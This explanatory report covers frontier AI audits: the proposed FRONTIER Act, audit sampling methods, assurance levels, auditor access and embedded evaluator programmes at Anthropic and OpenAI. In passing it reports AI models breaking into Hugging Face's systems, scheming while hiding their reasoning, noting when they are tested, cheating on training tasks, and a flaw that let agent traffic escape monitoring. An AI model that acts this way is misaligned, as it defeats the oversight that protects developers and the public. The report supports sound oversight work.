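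An IVO would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so managers could not ask for changes before the government saw the findings. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplementary report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident or a substantial change to a model.

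### A weak framework that a company follows

Homewood and colleagues' distinction between compliance and adequacy becomes a legal one in this bill. Consider an imaginary company, Alder, which is large enough to need both checks. Its framework contains four promises:

- to test each model for a week before public release,
- to treat a model as dangerous only if it supplies a complete recipe for a biological weapon,
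- to let a named executive decide when employees may start using a model, and
- to review the logs of internal use once a month.

The compliance auditor examines Alder's last six releases and finds that Alder tested for a week before each one. No model supplied a complete recipe. The executive signed every decision about internal use, and staff reviewed the logs in all twelve months, though one review was three days late. The auditor notes the delay and concludes that Alder substantially complied with its framework.

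The IVO looks at the same records and asks whether these promises are enough. It learns that employees used the newest model for four months before its week of testing began. The model never wrote out a full recipe, but it corrected a tester's mistakes at each step, which could help an attacker just as much. If the model broke into another system the day after a log review, the break-in might go unnoticed for a month. The IVO finds Alder's protection inadequate and recommends testing before internal use, a lower threshold for danger, and daily log reviews.

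Both conclusions are correct. New York's A11636 would require an audit somewhere between these two checks. The verifier could criticise Alder's framework for being vague, but Alder's promises are clear, and their flaw is that they are too weak.

Federal minimum standards might catch some of this earlier. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to set minimum requirements for frameworks. If those rules required testing before internal use, Alder's framework would violate them. But the Under Secretary can't anticipate every new model when setting general minimums, which is the main argument for having someone judge each company individually.

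Compliance is easier than adequacy to judge consistently and to enforce in court. Two competent auditors should usually agree on whether Alder tested its models for a week, even though competent experts may disagree about whether a week is enough. But a company that faces fines for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. An adequacy judgement helps counter this by identifying when the company has promised too little.

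The bill's standard for an adequate result is loose, however. Risk reduction is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but has a one-in-100 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. It would still pass if Alder could cut the chance of disaster to one in 1,000 for $20 million and chose not to. The bill also leaves open how an IVO should weigh lives against profits or scientific discoveries, so much would depend on the Under Secretary's rules.

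The bill also doesn't clearly punish a company for failing the assessment. Alder would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done or planned to do in response. The IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough, and its opinion would go to the Under Secretary. Alder could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an IVO, withholding records or misrepresenting its plans. Rejecting the IVO's advice isn't on the list of offences, although later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. Unless the danger were imminent, enforcement would depend mostly on publicity and pressure from the Commerce Department.

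### Emergency orders

If an IVO concludes that a model's inadequate protection poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when the IVO reaches that conclusion, so it can spend longer than that investigating a suspicion. The IVO cannot itself stop the model.

The Secretary may issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary makes a preliminary judgement that the danger is imminent. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the risk is too pressing. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

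A provisional order lasts 45 days at most. The company has ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must find in writing that there is an imminent catastrophic risk and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

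Courts could review a final order, but until one was issued, they could block a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's two most recent major releases came 69 days apart, so a developer could lose much of its lead to a mistaken 45-day suspension. But an order that had to wait for a judge might come too late to prevent an attack.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as any that is foreseeable and material, and an imminent one as "present or impending." Under a literal reading, a small but real danger that exists today might qualify as imminent. A cautious IVO could refer many such cases to the Secretary, while a company would argue that Congress meant only an approaching disaster.

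The section would also be the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give companies some protection from improvised orders, but if the Secretary were unwilling to act, no other official could act on those grounds.

### The dispute over the bill

King's main argument for the bill is that technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date, whereas licensed experts can change their methods as models change. The tiers also reserve the most expensive scrutiny for the companies with the largest operations. The new draft impressed some critics of the earlier one, including Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI. King reports that Bullock had called the earlier draft "net-negative as written" but described the new one as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

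King also wants Congress to change the definition of a frontier model. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but not lower it. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, that model could fall outside the law. This objection is strong, but Congress could easily meet it by letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold too, or by adding a test of the model's abilities.

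The hardest dispute is over state laws. The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. States could still make laws of general application, regulate how businesses use AI, and protect children. Their attorneys general could also sue companies for breaking the federal rules.

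It is unclear which state laws the clause covers. King describes it as applying to new state laws, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of its targets, and all three are already enacted. "New" could mean passed after the federal law or additional to what federal law requires. Congress should settle this before a vote, because the Illinois audits would survive only under the first reading.

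Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors want uniform national rules in place of a patchwork. A company facing several conflicting audit laws would waste effort it could spend on safety. So far the conflict is modest, because the three state laws share a template and only one requires an audit. Illinois law also offers a simpler solution. A company can comply by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent, if those rules include audits at least as strict as the state's own.

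When Pritzker signed SB 315, he defended state action by saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, according to the Daily Herald. King notes that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states had already opposed the Great American AI Act's override of state laws. That draft would have displaced state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. The FRONTIER Act's override covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

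The override's timing is also a problem, because it has no delayed start and would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. Companies would have a year before they needed a federal framework or a compliance audit. The deadline for IVO assessments could be later still, because it depends on when the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO that has room for a client. A state might therefore be unable to enforce its own rules before the federal ones had begun. Congress could avoid this by delaying the override until the first federal audits were complete.

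In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers that the company backed one of the bill's central proposals, independent assessment of the largest developers. It was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company endorsed only parts of the bill. Its support makes it harder to argue that outside assessment is unworkable for a leading developer, but gives little indication of whether the assessment would be strict enough. OpenAI could also benefit from a single national rule, and it can afford an IVO more easily than a smaller rival that is about to cross the threshold.

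The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, and that it had gone no further by early September. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its supporters must reintroduce it in the next Congress.

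## How does an audit reach a conclusion?

An auditor has to turn a developer's general statements about safety into a conclusion that outsiders can rely on, whether a law, a contract or a public promise calls for the audit. The auditor and the developer first agree on what the audit will cover and which criteria apply. The auditor then breaks broad claims into specific ones, gathers and tests evidence, hears the developer's objections, and reports a conclusion and its limits.

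An imaginary developer, Rowan, promises in its safety framework to monitor internal use of its models and respond promptly to dangerous behaviour. Much of that use is by AI agents, models that carry out long tasks, such as writing code or running experiments, with little supervision. Rowan hires an auditor to check the promise.

### Agreeing the scope and criteria

The scope sets out which models, uses, risks and dates the auditor will examine. Auditing only the chat assistant that Rowan's employees use would be quick, but it would miss the agents, which can change code and reach other systems. So the auditor asks to cover all internal use from July to September.

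Brundage and colleagues want a contract to define the audit's scope, but they would let the auditor adjust it later because important problems may appear only partway through. A developer may reasonably resist this because an open-ended search costs more and exposes more secrets. The two sides could agree in advance what would justify a wider search, such as evidence that some agents bypass the monitoring system.

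The criteria are the standards against which the auditor judges the evidence. Rowan's framework doesn't define "promptly", but Rowan's internal procedures require a review within a day, so the auditor adopts that deadline. Before seeing any results, the auditor should also write down how to measure a day and what will count as a failure. Otherwise, an auditor who finds many reviews that took 26 hours might decide that a day was only a rough target. Scientists call this pre-registration, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for audits.

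### From a promise to checkable claims

A reviewer could grade each promise in a safety framework as written. Homewood and colleagues note that this is cheap and easy for outsiders to follow, but leaves a lot to interpretation. A reviewer could also grade the maturity of the company's processes, on a scale from improvised to continuously improving. Finance and technology companies commonly use a more concrete method, which lists what must be true for the company to keep its promise, and then the controls (policies, processes and technical measures) that make it true. The reviewer tests a random sample of those controls.

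Rowan's auditor reduces the promise to four claims:

- The monitoring system logs every internal use of a model.
- The system flags dangerous behaviour in the logs.
- A trained employee reviews every flagged use within a day.
- That employee stops or reports anything dangerous.

Evidence could show any of these claims to be false. The auditor has to check them separately, because Rowan could review every flag within an hour and still miss most dangerous behaviour if the system flagged very little of it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same division for real assessments of internal monitoring, with assessors asking whether the monitoring covers the activity that matters, whether it reliably flags harm, and whether staff handle the flags properly.

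Some promises are too vague to audit this way. Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 framework, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain final decisions. Nothing the company did could break that promise. An auditor can suggest a more definite version for next time or report that compliance was impossible to determine, both of which are more honest than recording a pass.

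### Gathering evidence

Organisation charts and board minutes show who is responsible for Rowan's monitoring, and written procedures show what staff should do. To learn what staff actually do, the auditor interviews them and follows a few cases from alert to decision. System logs and the auditor's own tests show how the software behaved. A review based only on charts, minutes and public statements would expose few secrets, but Homewood and colleagues point out that it would give little assurance, because such documents don't record failures in daily work.

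Every source has weaknesses. Procedures describe what managers intended. Employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, have a financial stake in a release, or doubt that speaking up will change anything. Logs contain only what the software captured. The auditor therefore looks for places where the sources conflict. Suppose an engineer says that nobody works on flags at weekends, but the log shows that flags raised on a Saturday were closed the same day. The auditor should find out which person or script closed them.

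### Checking the developer's tests or running new ones

An auditor can examine the tests a developer has already run or design new ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls the first "confirmation" and the second "robustness". It also describes a third function, "supplementation", in which outsiders help with the developer's own testing rather than check its claims. An outside firm named in a company's safety report may have done any of these jobs, so readers need to know which.

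Confirmation can take several forms, which catch different mistakes. Suppose a developer asks its model 200 questions about pathogens to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. An assessor who reruns the test might find a scoring error, or discover that small changes in wording change the result. Rerunning the test would not show whether the questions measure the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbiology. An assessor who reviews the test's design could judge that, but would miss the scoring error. A third assessor, who follows the argument from the results to the decision to release the model, might notice that the developer treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

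In all these forms of confirmation, the assessor depends on the developer's choice of tests. If the developer never tested whether the model could help an attacker obtain a pathogen, repeating its tests perfectly won't answer that question, though a new test might.

A careful rerun of a developer's test can be more useful than a weak new test. The Frontier Model Forum warns that outsiders' methods vary in quality and that few experts are good at both drawing out a model's abilities and judging the danger they pose. An auditor with limited time might rerun only the tests whose results are surprising or close to a danger threshold, and spend the rest on what the developer didn't test.

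The auditor's own tests can also mislead. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, studied a common type of audit, where the auditor makes small changes to a safety benchmark to see whether it measures what it should. They found that details of the implementation could produce an audit's conclusion without leaving any sign in the reported numbers. When they applied six checks to their own results, none of the results was strong enough to count as confirmation. They studied only two models and five benchmarks, so their work doesn't show how common the problem is. Still, their findings give auditors a good reason to keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work.

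### Sampling 300 flagged cases

Rowan claims that an employee reviews every flagged use within a day. Its system flagged 20,000 uses between July and September. A computer could compare the timestamps of all 20,000 in seconds, but to find out whether a person really examined each case, the auditor has to open the file and read the reviewer's notes. The auditor therefore draws 300 cases at random from the full list. Rowan must not choose the cases, because it could pick the ones with the best records.

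If all 300 pass, some of the other 19,700 may still have failed, but probably not many. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 cases with no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At a higher failure rate, the chance would be even smaller. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below an upper bound of about 1%. When a sample has no failures, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of cases, here 3/300. A sample of 30 with no failures would give an upper bound of only about 10%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases with no failures.

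Now suppose that two of the 300 cases fail. The failure rate in the sample is 0.7%, but the 95% upper bound rises to about 2.1%. If the true rate were 2.1%, a sample of 300 would contain two failures or fewer only about 5% of the time. At that rate, about 420 of the 20,000 flags would have late or missing reviews, compared with 200 at the upper bound for a clean sample. The two failures show that Rowan's claim is false as written, because Rowan said "every". The auditor should find out whether the two cases share something, such as a team or a weekend, because other cases that share it may also have failed.

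### Looking for uses that nobody flagged

Neither figure covers uses that the system never logged or never flagged, because the sample could not include them. Suppose Rowan's agents took 1,000 dangerous actions over the three months. The system logged 900 of them and flagged 720 of those, and staff reviewed 99% of the flagged actions, about 713, within a day. Rowan's claim about flagged uses would be very nearly true, but about 287 of the 1,000 dangerous actions would not have been reviewed within a day.

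To find unlogged uses, the auditor needs a record that doesn't come from the monitoring system. The computers that run the models may keep their own count of requests. If they handled 10 million requests in a week and the monitoring log contains 9.4 million, the auditor should ask what happened to the other 600,000. The auditor can also use different teams' tools to start agents and check whether the agents' actions appear in the log.

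METR found a weakness of this kind at Anthropic in March 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, changing a single setting caused the software to misclassify an internal agent's traffic, which made Anthropic much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. A sample of flagged cases, however large, would not have revealed it.

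To check whether the system misses dangerous behaviour, the auditor can plant harmless imitations of it, such as an attempt to copy a file of fake passwords, and count how many the system flags. If it flags 45 out of 50, it has missed 10% of the planted cases, but it could do much worse on kinds of behaviour that the auditor didn't think of. Reading a random sample of unflagged log entries is less useful when dangerous entries are rare. If the auditor read 300 entries out of 10 million and found nothing dangerous, the upper bound of 1% would still allow for 100,000 dangerous ones.

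### Settling disputes and writing the conclusion

The auditor sends Rowan a draft that lists the two failures. Rowan replies that in one case the reviewer finished on time but recorded the decision a day later, and supplies the reviewer's messages as proof. The auditor checks them and withdraws that failure, which lowers the upper bound to about 1.6%. Rowan also argues that the other case shouldn't count because it fell on a public holiday. The auditor's written criteria made no exception for holidays, so that failure stands.

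Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies set opportunities to correct facts and respond to draft findings, with the auditor keeping those responses on record. An arbitrator could settle remaining disputes. If a company refuses access without good reason, they think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, as other kinds of auditors do.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish its own reply when a disagreement remains. They also mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before the assessor publishes anything. Such contracts might persuade a nervous company to try an assessment, but the public would then see mostly the assessments that went well.

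The final report should give the scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and any recommendations. Rowan's auditor reports that staff reviewed 299 of 300 randomly chosen flagged uses within a day, that the system flagged 45 of 50 planted cases, and that 600,000 requests in one week had no log entry. The auditor concludes that Rowan reviews flags promptly, with rare exceptions, but that the evidence does not support its broader promise to monitor internal use. The auditor should also state which version of the monitoring system the findings cover.

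### Limited and reasonable assurance

How much of this work is worth doing depends on how confident the reader needs to be. Auditors in other industries usually offer either limited or reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor does less checking and reports finding nothing to suggest that the claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, which is still not a guarantee, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the claim is correct in all material respects, meaning that it contains no errors large enough to change a reader's decision.

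In Rowan's case, an auditor could give limited assurance about the review times after reading the procedures, interviewing the head of monitoring and opening 20 files. Reasonable assurance about monitoring as a whole would require the random sample, the separate count of requests and the planted cases. Limited assurance costs less and might satisfy a business that uses Rowan's chatbot to draft emails, but it should not satisfy a government that wants to know whether Rowan's agents could break into other systems unnoticed, because a mistaken conclusion there would do much more harm.

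Assurance describes confidence in the conclusion, which may be unfavourable. An auditor can have very strong evidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues extend this idea to frontier AI with four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Scope | Access | Duration | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One AI system and the decisions about it | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company states |
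| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems, and the company's wider practices | Some view of the model's internals; samples of logs; computing records; interviews across the company | Months at least | That the areas sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | All the company's activities | Full access to models, and to any process, decision or relevant employee | Several years | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
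| AAL-4, very high | All activities, including any the company tries to hide | Tamper-evident records, computing hardware and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography |

The levels differ most in how much dishonesty the audit can withstand. At AAL-1, an auditor might accept Rowan's signed statement about its review times. At AAL-2, the auditor would draw the 300 cases but assume that Rowan hadn't forged the files. At AAL-3, the auditor would watch the reviews as they happened and compare them with Rowan's use of computing power, so Rowan would find it hard to hide a large group of unmonitored agents. At AAL-4, the auditor would allow for the chance that Rowan had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

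The two lower levels are therefore better at catching carelessness than fraud. By rerunning a sample of the company's tests, an AAL-2 auditor can discover that the company published only its best results, but would probably miss a secret training run.

Brundage and colleagues recommend at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. For a leading developer, even the most expensive audit would cost little compared with training a model, so price alone is a weak argument against AAL-2.

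In January 2026, AAL-2 was expected to be feasible by the middle of the year. METR's review at Anthropic in March included access to internal systems, but one person did it in three weeks, whereas AAL-2 requires months. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing whether people adequately understand the research inside AI companies as AI does more of it, and concludes that AAL-2 would provide enough access and time. Under the proposal, the required standard of understanding would be the same at every assurance level. This rule is sensible for other audits too, because a less thorough audit should not lower the standard a company has to meet, even if it leaves more doubt about whether the company met it.

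AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend partly on techniques that do not yet exist in usable form. The hardest problem is completeness, or showing that the company has left out nothing important, because someone could switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out on a USB stick. Accounting for all of a company's computing power would partly address this. If the company's records cover only 80% of what its chips did, the other 20% could have been used to train an undisclosed model. Researchers are also working on cryptographic proofs that would let a company prove how it trained a model, or that the model has a certain property, without revealing the model. As of January, these methods were too inefficient for frontier models.

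In the meantime, companies or governments could pay rewards to whistleblowers, and auditors could work inside the developer. Brundage and colleagues think pilots of AAL-3 could start with these simpler methods, though the methods would take a lot of staff time and be hard to extend to every developer. In January, the researchers considered AAL-4 infeasible but thought it might become possible by late 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

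### No settled standard for acceptable risk

Rowan's auditor had a convenient criterion because Rowan's procedures already set a limit of one day. But there is no agreement on whether a day is fast enough, how many late reviews are tolerable, or how likely a catastrophe must be before a company has to hold back a model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. Existing laws mostly require companies to have safety policies without specifying how strict those policies must be.

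Critics can object that an auditor has no sound basis for calling a developer safe. The company's own standard may be too weak to rely on. If auditors use their personal judgement instead, they may disagree, and the company can hire the more lenient one.

Auditing specific claims partly answers this objection. An auditor does not need a theory of acceptable risk to establish that staff reviewed 299 of 300 cases on time, or that the monitoring system missed five of 50 planted cases. Insurers and regulators can each decide whether those figures are good enough for their purposes. The findings could also help people write standards. If audits showed that one developer reviewed flags within ten minutes while another took a day, a regulator could reasonably ask the slower developer to explain the difference.

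Someone has to choose which claims the auditor examines. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a method for limiting safety claims to what the tests support, and warns that the method could become "compliance theatre" if the developer alone sets the terms. A developer could also submit only its most convenient claims for audit. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes a register of claims that shows readers which ones the auditor examined.

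Even a well-chosen set of verified claims does not establish the overall risk. Rowan's claims about monitoring could all be true while the company faced a danger that none of them covered, and there is no accepted way to convert a 10% miss rate into a probability of disaster. Some writers propose that governments set the acceptable level of risk and private bodies work out how to meet it. This would leave the choice to people who answer to voters, but auditors, like assessors under the FRONTIER Act, would still need a credible way to estimate the risk.

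## What access do auditors need, and what do they get?

How much an audit can establish depends on what the developer lets the auditor see. Rowan's auditor found the 600,000 unlogged requests only because Rowan gave it access to its computers' own records. With only a customer's account, the auditor could have run thousands of tests on Rowan's chatbot without discovering them.

Until 2026, auditors usually got access only to the model itself, as in the outside tests of early versions that OpenAI has supported since GPT-4. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its staff and systems.

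### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public model | How the product responds to customers | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | What someone who defeated the safeguards could do | Whether the safeguards work |
| Reasoning traces | Some of the steps that led to an answer | Reasoning that the model does not write down |
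| Weights and other internals | What happens inside the model as it answers | Anything that today's methods cannot interpret |
| Training records | When a behaviour appeared, and what rewarded it | How people use the finished model |
| Internal-use logs | What the model did inside the company, and whether anyone noticed | Uses that the company did not log |
| Incident reports | How controls performed in a real failure | Failures that nobody noticed |
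| Staff interviews | How people really work, and which warnings they raised | Anything that staff do not know or will not say |

When the public model refuses a request, auditors cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter is hiding it. Suppose a chatbot refuses 98 of 100 requests for help with a dangerous experiment. If the version without safeguards answers 90 of the same requests correctly, the filter is almost the only thing preventing the chatbot from helping, and anyone who defeats it or steals the weights gets the full ability. If that version also fails, a weak filter matters much less.

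Reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before it answers, can reveal that the model gave a safe-looking answer for a bad reason. But Charnock and colleagues describe evidence that signs of scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal, can increase during training and then disappear from view. The model may stop writing the reasoning down or learn to phrase it innocently.

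Auditors have good reason to examine snapshots from training as well as the finished model. Charnock and colleagues report that while OpenAI was training its o3 model to be more capable, the model's written remarks about being in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. An auditor with only the final version could not tell when the rise began or which training tasks caused it. Training records also let an auditor look for tasks that reward cheating. Anthropic reviews its own training tasks for ones that might encourage a model to seek power, but it has not measured how well the review works, and some bad tasks have got through. An outsider could draw a random sample of the tasks and try to cheat on them.

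Access to a model's internals lets researchers study its calculations directly. They could also train the model further to find out how much training a thief would need to remove its safeguards. Auditors can do all of this on the developer's machines, without taking a copy of the weights.

Auditors need logs to examine how a developer uses its models internally, but logs may not be enough. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the models had done. They could ask staff how OpenAI had assembled the data, and they obtained a more complete set of transcripts than OpenAI had first supplied. But they could not query the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. Because there was so much material, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were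 often unreliable. Testing the finished model could not have replaced this work, because the incident arose much earlier in development, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out.

Auditors need to be able to question a company's staff, because records are of little use without explanation. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that having a million documents is no more useful to an auditor than having none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. One Anthropic employee told METR that strengthening training tasks was the company's main defence against models that cheat to earn rewards. An auditor can use an answer like that to decide which part of the company to examine closely. But an outsider's presence may also lead staff to move sensitive discussions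 to channels that the outsider cannot see.

### Letting outsiders in without letting secrets out

Material can still leak when assessors work remotely, because they usually need a key that works over the internet, and attackers commonly use stolen keys to break into organisations. Charnock and colleagues argue that an assessor in the developer's office can safely see more, because the material never has to leave the building.

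Other fields already give outsiders controlled access to confidential systems. Banks give visiting European Central Bank inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on secured computers and take no copies away, and every inspection is logged.

An AI developer could combine these methods. The assessor would use a company laptop that opens only what the assessment needs. To study a million internal records, the assessor would run the analysis on the developer's machines, have someone check the results for secrets, and leave with a one-page table. Software would record what the assessor opened, and the developer could cut off access if something looked wrong.

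Tests on live systems need extra care because a simulated attack can set off real alarms. The developer could label the assessor's traffic so that security staff can filter out the alerts. But staff who know an alert is a test may handle it better than usual, so the label should be hidden from anyone whose response the assessor wants to measure.

Many of these precautions also give the developer power over the audit. If its lawyers read the assessor's notes before they leave the building, the developer learns the findings early, and employees may tell the assessor less. An independent custodian could hold the notes instead. Narrow permissions protect unrelated secrets, but an assessor who can open only what was listed in advance is unlikely to find a problem nobody expected. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose starting with the access of an employee who does similar work and requiring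 the developer to justify every refusal.

Assessors also remember what they learn and could take that knowledge to a competitor. A contract can make them wait before joining one, which could make them a smaller risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move to a rival immediately.

Developers also worry that outside assessments could become evidence against them. A federal court once ordered the American bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach. A developer that lets outsiders document its failures may therefore take on a legal risk that rivals avoid by refusing access. This disadvantage would largely disappear if the law required every leading developer to give assessors access.

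### Amodei's plan to verify a slowdown

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed using embedded evaluators to check whether AI companies were keeping promises to slow down. Amodei believed that progress had accelerated drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident and feared that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

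Under the plan, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls embedding the evaluators the key step in making any such promises verifiable. They would check whether a company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. He committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same.

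What evaluators would have to verify depends on what the companies promise. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders to confirm that they have. He does not want training to stop. If a company promised to finish certain safety tests before its next large training run, an evaluator could check the dates in its records, but would find it harder to judge whether the tests were good enough.

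A limit on the speed of progress would be even harder to verify. Amodei has since proposed one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to a letter from White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Amodei's principles for legislation include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

METR has tried to measure that speed at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. With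 a margin that wide, evaluators could not reliably tell whether a company had slowed by a quarter. They could more easily notice if it had started a large training run it had promised to postpone.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic began to carry out Amodei's commitment within about a month. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

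The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the terms for publishing METR's reports. Anthropic cannot veto the reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

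On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes a more limited programme that divides the work among four organisations.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo's team will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

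METR is to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for bad behaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating by its models.

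Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it is closer to research help for OpenAI than to an outside check.

The table compares the three arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
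|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers | OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Assessors | Six | Six | A team that OpenAI must approve |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
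| Publication | METR's own reports, with no company veto | Two reports | One report, on released models only |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, but OpenAI provides computing, equipment and a workspace. METR also took no money from Anthropic for its eleven-week assessment, though it had free use of the company's models.

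*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That delay is sensible for a security hole that an attacker could use, but for other findings it could let a company release a model before customers read the criticism of it. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's progress on 5 November, a week after its staff finished.

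Two of OpenAI's restrictions could matter more than the short timetable. Under one of them, Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues often close alerts without reading them, but the logs record only that someone closed each alert. If OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's claim, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish the claim. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also limits what Apollo can do with employee conversations, the source Chiodo considers most important.

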